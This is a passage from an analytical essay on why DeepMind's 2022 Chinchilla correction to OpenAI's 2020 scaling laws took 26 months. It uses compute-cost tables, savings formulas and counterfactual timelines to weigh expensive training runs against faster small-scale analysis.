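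Depending on the dataset, the most pessimistic fit forecast that reaching the same loss would take between 14 and 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic fit forecast. At this scale, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, lowering the loss by 0.01 nats at Gopher's budget takes about 45% more compute.

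Some of the spread came from imperfect searches. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that divides the possible constants into regions, calculates the lowest fitting error each region could contain, and discards any region that cannot improve on the best fit so far. They found that the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the true minimum. But a better search would not remove the spread entirely. In a simulated dataset, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

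These forecasts all assumed 20 tokens per parameter, so they are not direct evidence for or against the equal-growth exponent. They do show that it is risky to predict results at a much larger budget from one fitted curve.

### What the new allocation is worth

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much compute a developer would waste by following OpenAI's rule. Their calculation assumes that DeepMind's published equation is correct:

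1. For a budget of C FLOPs, OpenAI's rule gives N = 3.6×10^−6 × C^0.73 parameters and D = 4.6×10^4 × C^0.27 tokens.
2. DeepMind's equation gives the loss of that model.
3. The same equation gives the smaller budget at which the best split would reach the same loss.
4. The ratio of the two budgets, M(C), is the saving from changing the split.

Putting these together gives

M(C) = 1.85×10^−20 × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512.

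The brackets contain the model-size and data terms of the loss under OpenAI's rule. As compute grows, the data term shrinks much more slowly than the size term, so lack of text accounts for a growing share of the loss.

The table gives the value of this formula at several budgets. The last column repeats the calculation with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Budget, FLOPs | Saving, DeepMind's published constants | Saving, refitted constants |
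|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 10^21 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.3×10^22 | 3.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 3.15×10^23 (GPT-3) | 11 times | 5.4 times |
| 5.76×10^23 (Gopher) | 14 times | 6.5 times |
| 3.8×10^25 (largest Llama 3) | 84 times | 27 times |

At GPT-3's budget, OpenAI's rule would waste more than four-fifths of the compute under either set of constants. The refit roughly halves the saving at that budget because its larger data exponent makes the data term fall faster, so a shortage of text does less harm. Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler power law for budgets of around 10^23 FLOPs and above, but it is a poor substitute for the full formula, giving a saving of 3.0 at 10^23 instead of 7.3.

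The calculation assumes the 2022 laws, so it cannot be evidence for them. It also assumes a developer who followed OpenAI's rule exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which rule many developers used. GPT-3 and Gopher were both much smaller than OpenAI's rule recommended. For their actual sizes and token counts, DeepMind's published equation gives a 3.0-fold saving for GPT-3 and a 3.9-fold saving for Gopher. With the refitted constants, the savings are only 1.6-fold and 2.0-fold.

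The correction would therefore have saved roughly half to three-quarters of the training compute for Gopher, and a somewhat smaller share for GPT-3. The savings would have grown much larger if developers had kept following the 2020 rule. At the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model, that rule gives 17 trillion parameters and only 370 billion tokens.

### Training beyond the compute-optimal ratio

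Developers train many recent models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model takes less compute to run. With the refitted constants, a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training would take 30% more compute, but running the model would take half as much per token, so it would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which is more than 4,000 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. Czech and colleagues note that developers often overtrain small and medium-sized models in this way but still train many of their largest models close to the compute-optimal ratio.

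## What filled the 26 months: training runs, calendar time or analysis

DeepMind published its correction 796 days after OpenAI published its scaling laws. On a machine as fast as the one that trained Gopher, running DeepMind's experiments and training Chinchilla would have taken roughly 53 days. A well-designed study of small models could have found nearly the same exponent with the equivalent of half an hour on that machine, but only if its designers had known which settings mattered.

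### What each experiment cost

Rae and colleagues reported that DeepMind trained Gopher on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips for 920 hours. The run used 5.76×10^23 FLOPs, so the cluster averaged 1.7×10^17 operations a second, or 1.5×10^22 a day. The table uses this cluster as the large cluster of 2020.

The small machine in the table sustains 10^15 operations a second, so an experiment's compute in PF-days equals the number of days it takes on that machine. Porian and colleagues performed 3.03×10^21 operations in 22,300 A100 GPU-hours, or about 38 trillion a second per GPU, so 27 of those GPUs would match the small machine.

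| Experiment | FLOPs | Share of Gopher | Small machine | Gopher's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues: constant learning rate | 1.54×10^20 | 0.03% | 1.8 days | 15 minutes |
| Porian and colleagues: tuning | 2.04×10^20 | 0.04% | 2.4 days | 20 minutes |
| Porian and colleagues: matched decay | 2.99×10^20 | 0.05% | 3.5 days | 29 minutes |
| Porian and colleagues: whole project | 3.03×10^21 | 0.5% | 35 days | 5 hours |
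| DeepMind: two-model test | 2×10^21 | 0.3% | 23 days | 3 hours |
| DeepMind: IsoFLOP runs (estimate) | 5×10^22 | 9% | 590 days | 3.4 days |
| DeepMind: all 400 runs (rough estimate) | 2.3×10^23 | 40% | 7 years | 15 days |
| GPT-3 | 3.15×10^23 | 55% | 10 years | 21 days |
| Gopher | 5.76×10^23 | 100% | 18 years | 38 days |
| Chinchilla | 5.76×10^23 | 100% | 18 years | 38 days |

The last column divides compute by speed. A small model can't keep 4,096 chips busy, so the low-compute experiments would take longer to run than the minutes listed, which only measure their share of the machine's capacity.

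Hoffmann and colleagues did not report the total compute for their runs. The nine IsoFLOP budgets add up to 5.1×10^21 FLOPs, and the estimate assumes ten model sizes at each budget, for a total of 5.1×10^22. With seven sizes the total would be 3.6×10^22, and with fifteen it would be 7.7×10^22. The row for all 400 runs assumes that the others used as much compute on average as these 90, so its figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

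Runs at the largest budget use most of the compute in a study like this. Porian and colleagues doubled the budget at each step, so their eleven smaller budgets together about equal the largest. With a constant learning rate, the six or seven models trained to the largest budget also supply most of the losses needed at smaller budgets. Six runs of 2.56×10^19 FLOPs total 1.54×10^20, almost exactly the compute reported. In DeepMind's IsoFLOP estimate, the budget of 3×10^21 FLOPs makes up 59% of the total.

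### The sequence of events

| Date | Event | Months after the 2020 laws |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2020 | OpenAI publishes its scaling laws | 0 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | 4 |
| October 2020 | OpenAI reports similar exponents for images, video and mathematics | 9 |
| November and December 2020 | DeepMind trains Gopher | 9 to 11 |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes the Gopher paper | 22 |
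| No date given | DeepMind runs its sweep, then trains Chinchilla | 26 at the latest |
| 29 March 2022 | DeepMind publishes the Chinchilla paper | 26 |

By the dates Rae and colleagues gave, Gopher finished training about a year before their paper came out. For a large part of the 26 months, DeepMind therefore already had a model of Gopher's size and a dataset and cluster large enough to train Chinchilla.

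Hoffmann and colleagues gave no dates for their sweep or for Chinchilla's training. Their model card dates Chinchilla to March 2022, the month the paper was published. The sweep must have come before Chinchilla's training, because DeepMind used its results to choose the model's size. At the speed of Gopher's cluster, the two together would take about 53 days. Even if evaluation and writing took no time, the sweep must have begun by early February 2022, and it probably began months earlier.

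DeepMind seems to have applied the idea in its experiments fairly late. In February 2022, it published a study of routed models, which send each token through only part of the network. The Chinchilla paper's four lead authors had all worked on that study. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that it had used a fixed number of training tokens, as OpenAI had, and might therefore have underestimated the benefit of routing. The team presumably planned those runs before it had settled on matching the training length to the budget.

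The same four people also co-wrote the Gopher paper and a paper on models that look up text in a database, both from December 2021. They published four large papers in four months, so they can't have spent all of 2021 on the allocation problem.

The 796 days divide roughly as follows:

- **Before Gopher's training began:** 283 days. OpenAI published GPT-3 and the October follow-up, and no laboratory published a test of the allocation rule.
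- **Training Gopher:** 38 days within the last two months of 2020.
- **From January 2021 to publication:** 453 days. The sweep and Chinchilla account for about 53 of them if they had the whole cluster.

That leaves about 400 days after Gopher's training for everything else, including evaluating Gopher, noticing the problem, designing the sweep, waiting for chips, writing and internal review. The published dates do not show how long each took. Competition for hardware could account for much of that time. If the sweep had only a tenth of the cluster, it would have taken five months instead of 15 days.

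### The case for expensive runs

DeepMind's models were large enough that it could find the right exponent without knowing what had gone wrong in OpenAI's experiments. Porian and colleagues acknowledged that larger scale may effectively remove every problem they had identified.

The largest budget in DeepMind's IsoFLOP runs was 3×10^21 FLOPs. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for that budget has 5 billion parameters and trains on 100 billion tokens. OpenAI's warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens would take up only 1.6% of that run, and the output layer would hold about 3% of the parameters. A laboratory that ran the comparison at larger budgets, and matched the length of training to each budget, would therefore have got a better answer without finding any mistake.

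If DeepMind's 400 runs used 2.3×10^23 FLOPs in total, this approach took about 70% as much compute as training GPT-3. Very few organisations could have devoted that much compute to measurement in 2020. OpenAI would have had to use nearly as much compute to plan its largest model as to train it.

Hoffmann and colleagues also needed large runs to find that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute. A study confined to small budgets would have had to extrapolate much further. Chinchilla's budget is about 23,000 times the largest in Porian and colleagues' main experiments, but only about 200 times the largest in DeepMind's IsoFLOP runs. When Porian and colleagues repeated their analysis without the larger budgets, the estimated exponent became less accurate and less certain.

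Finally, someone had to persuade other developers. A loss difference of 0.02 nats between two small models is easy to dismiss, and models that small lack most of the abilities developers care about. Chinchilla answered more exam questions correctly than a model four times its size. Developers planning to spend millions of dollars on a training run had good reason to prefer that kind of evidence.

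However, Chinchilla helped persuade people of a result that DeepMind had already found. DeepMind trained it because the sweep had pointed to a model of about that size, and the sweep could have started with tests that used much less compute.

### The case for analysis

The constant-rate experiment and its tuning used 3.6×10^20 FLOPs, or 0.06% of Gopher's compute. OpenAI's own study used at least as much. By the 6ND rule, a single full-length run of a 708-million-parameter model under OpenAI's standard recipe takes about 5.6×10^20 FLOPs, more than the constant-rate experiment and its tuning combined. OpenAI could therefore have measured an exponent near 0.5 in January 2020 with less compute than one of its longer runs used.

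DeepMind's two-model test is even simpler because it requires no new theory. At 10^21 FLOPs per model, the two training runs together would have used 0.6% of GPT-3's compute.

Some of the evidence required no new training runs because it was in OpenAI's paper. Readers could have noticed that the warm-up was too long, and could have questioned the allocation rule because the compute and data laws contradicted each other.

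Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their batch size was wrong for many of the runs. A footnote explains that they didn't train at the critical batch size because it depends on the target loss and so is "a moving target". This was a reasonable way to save effort, but it meant they used a correction formula where they could have run an experiment. Porian and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing one batch size for each model size.

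The best evidence that compute was not the only obstacle is that Porian and colleagues published their small-scale explanation only in June 2024, 53 months after OpenAI's paper. GPUs had become much faster and more common by then, and many research groups had been able to afford the experiment for years. Interest probably fell after Chinchilla settled the practical issue, but that explains only the last 27 of the 53 months.

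### Why the error was hard to notice

A third cause of the delay was that choosing the wrong model size did not produce an obviously bad model. Kaplan and colleagues derived how much extra compute a model needs if its size is wrong. Let r be its size divided by the best size for the target loss. With their constants, the compute rises by a factor of

r × [1 + 10(1 − r^−0.076)]^−1.32.

The number 10 is the ratio of the exponents for training steps and model size, 0.76 and 0.076, and 1.32 is 1/0.76. The first r accounts for the extra compute a larger model uses per token, and the bracket accounts for the smaller number of training steps it needs. At r = 2.2, the bracket is 1.58, and raising it to the power −1.32 gives 0.55. The larger model needs 45% fewer steps, but each takes 2.2 times as much compute, so total compute is 1.20 times as high.

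The same calculation works with DeepMind's form of the loss. A larger model lowers the size term, so it can reach the target loss with a larger data term, which means fewer tokens. The last column below uses the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit.

| Size relative to the best | Compute needed, 2020 fit | Compute needed, refitted 2022 equation |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 4.9 times | 2.1 times |
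| 0.6 | 1.16 times | 1.12 times |
| 2.2 times | 1.20 times | 1.19 times |
| 4 times | 1.61 times | 1.59 times |
| 6 times | 2.04 times | 2.03 times |

The two laws give very different optimal model sizes but almost the same penalty for a model that is too large. In both, this penalty does not depend on the compute budget. A developer who chose a model four times too large would use about 60% more compute than necessary, but the model would still be better than any earlier one, and the mistake would not cause a failed run or a visible bend in any curve.

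The 2020 fit gives a much larger penalty for models that are too small. In that fit, a compute-optimal run ends only 10% above the loss the model would reach if training continued forever, which leaves little room to use a smaller model. Below 0.29 of the best size, the formula has no solution, because the model would level off above the target loss however long it trained.

This discouraged the experiment that would have exposed the error. At GPT-3's budget, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 51 billion parameters, while OpenAI's rule gives at least 312 billion. A developer who trusted the 2020 formulas would have calculated that a 51-billion-parameter model could not reach the target loss with any amount of training text, so training one as a test would have looked like a waste of money.

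Random variation also made small tests difficult. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeated runs differed by roughly 0.02 nats, about the same as the predicted gap in DeepMind's two-model test. If 0.02 is the standard deviation, a laboratory would need about eight runs of each model for the gap to be twice its standard error. Those runs would have used 1.6×10^22 FLOPs, or 5% of GPT-3's compute.

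Some of the noise in OpenAI's results may have come from its training text. Porian and colleagues found considerably more variation between runs on OpenWebText2, which resembles OpenAI's dataset, than on RefinedWeb. They suspected that differences in document length were responsible. At a loss of 3 nats, they set the standard deviation at 0.01 for OpenWebText2 and 0.002 for RefinedWeb. With a standard deviation of 0.002, one run of each model would be enough to detect a gap of 0.02 nats.

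The incentive to look for an error was also weaker in 2020 than later. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's and DeepMind's rules are about equally efficient over the range of OpenAI's experiments but differ increasingly in efficiency above it. They also cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, or about 20-fold over 26 months. Under DeepMind's published constants, if a developer's compute budget had grown that much from 10^21 FLOPs, the compute saving from switching to DeepMind's rule would have risen from 1.8-fold to about fourfold.

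Gundlach and colleagues use cases like this to argue that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may explain much of the measured progress in algorithms. They account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency from 2017 to 2023, attributing 352-fold to replacing LSTMs with transformers and 3.7-fold to the new allocation. The 3.7-fold gain is about 16% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Their argument concerns how much an idea improves efficiency, though, and an idea that helps little at small compute budgets can still be discovered with little compute.

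### The hindsight objection

Porian and colleagues knew from the start that an exponent of about 0.88 should have been 0.50, so they could look for the causes of the difference and stop when they reached 0.50. A researcher in 2020 would have had no target and would not have known that anything was wrong. Such a researcher might have fixed one error, obtained 0.7, noticed that it was close to OpenAI's adjusted value of 0.73 and concluded that the result was correct.

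The danger is greatest in the tuning, which Porian and colleagues did at DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Using that ratio probably had little effect on their exponent, but a researcher in 2020 would have had no reason to choose it, and tuning at several ratios would have multiplied the compute required.

The total compute used in their project is therefore a fairer guide than the compute used in its final experiments. All the runs that went into the paper came to 3.03×10^21 FLOPs, over eight times as much as the constant-rate experiment and the tuning. If researchers without the answer had needed ten times that, they would have used 3×10^22 FLOPs, or two days on Gopher's cluster. This would have been a major expense for a university, but it is about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3.

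Porian and colleagues also benefited from later methods. Their transformer design included several improvements developed after 2020 that make training more stable. They based their tuning approach on DeepSeek's, which had fitted trends for the best batch size and learning rate in 2024. They also raised the optimizer setting β2 for small batches, which is consistent with a theoretical result from 2022.

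All of these were within reach in 2020. Researchers could already search over batch sizes and learning rates, and the standard value of β2 in the Adam optimizer had been 0.999 since 2014. Porian and colleagues later calculated that they could have found similar settings using models of at most 57 million parameters, a simple rule for β2 and 1.44×10^19 FLOPs. That would take four hours on the small machine in the cost table, but the calculation depends on hindsight even more than the experiment did.

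The first two corrections are less open to the objection, because counting the output layer is arithmetic and a researcher can see that a warm-up is too long without having a view on the best ratio. These two changes alone lowered the exponent to 0.60.

Even that partial correction would have been useful. A developer could have started from the billion-parameter model that both sets of laws recommend at 1.2×10^20 FLOPs and scaled parameters with compute using an exponent of 0.60. For GPT-3's budget, this gives about 113 billion parameters and 465 billion tokens. According to the refitted equation, that model would have closed about 60% of the gap in loss between GPT-3 and the best possible split of the same budget. This would not have required tuning anything at 20 tokens per parameter or knowing that the final exponent was 0.50.

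One warning sign might have worked without hindsight, but OpenAI's errors concealed it. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a term for irreducible loss predicted the loss of larger runs well only after they had tuned the optimizer. They then trained a 901-million-parameter model with about 8×10^19 FLOPs, three times their largest earlier budget, and its loss of 2.943 nats fell on the predicted trend. They suggested that a predictable trend is a sign of good settings. In OpenAI's data, however, the errors nearly cancelled on a plot of loss against compute, so this test would probably have reassured a researcher in 2020.

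### How much time faster analysis could have saved

Hypothetical researchers start on 23 January 2020 with OpenAI's paper and access to a cluster like Gopher's. They can think, write code and analyse data almost instantly, but they have to use the hardware of 2020, so only the training runs delay them.

The optimistic estimate below assumes they find the important errors in one round of small experiments, repeat DeepMind's sweep on the whole cluster and train one full-size model. The cautious estimate assumes ten rounds of small experiments, a sweep on a quarter of the cluster, and full-size models trained one after the other, one for each allocation rule.

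| Stage | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments and tuning | 1 week | 10 weeks |
| Sweep with larger models | 2 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Full-size training | 5.5 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Total | 2 months | 7 months |
| Time saved out of 26 months | 24 months | 19 months |

On these assumptions, they would have had a full-size demonstration between late March and late August 2020, before DeepMind began training Gopher. The small experiments alone might have come early enough to influence GPT-3, but only in the optimistic case, because OpenAI published its results in May.

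Most of the remaining time is in the full-size run, and faster analysis would not shorten it. Chinchilla took roughly 700,000 training steps. To finish in 38 days, the cluster has to complete one every 4.7 seconds. A cluster half as fast would take 11 weeks. Each step must finish before the next can start, so extra chips would help only as far as a batch can usefully be divided among them.

Text would have been another constraint. For GPT-3's compute budget, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for about a trillion tokens. OpenAI had prepared about 500 billion, but could have trained on them twice. Porian and colleagues cite later work which found that repeating text up to four times works almost as well as using new text. Collecting another 500 billion tokens would have required machine time and engineering to download and filter more web pages, but no new ideas about scaling.

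The estimate's most generous assumption is that the researchers could have a cluster whenever they wanted one. In practice, they would have had to persuade whoever controlled it to train a much smaller model, despite a respected laboratory's formula and a new model that was performing well. Fast analysis could have produced better arguments and more small-scale evidence, but it could not have forced a decision or shortened a company's review before publication.

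In the opposite case, with researchers working at their actual speed on chips ten times faster, the sweep and Chinchilla would have taken about 5 days instead of 53, saving roughly seven weeks. With Gopher included, the saving would still be less than three months. This estimate leaves out an indirect benefit. A laboratory with faster chips would have trained larger models in its first experiments, and OpenAI's errors matter less for larger models. But even with ten times the compute in every run, OpenAI's smallest budgets would have been too small to avoid those errors.
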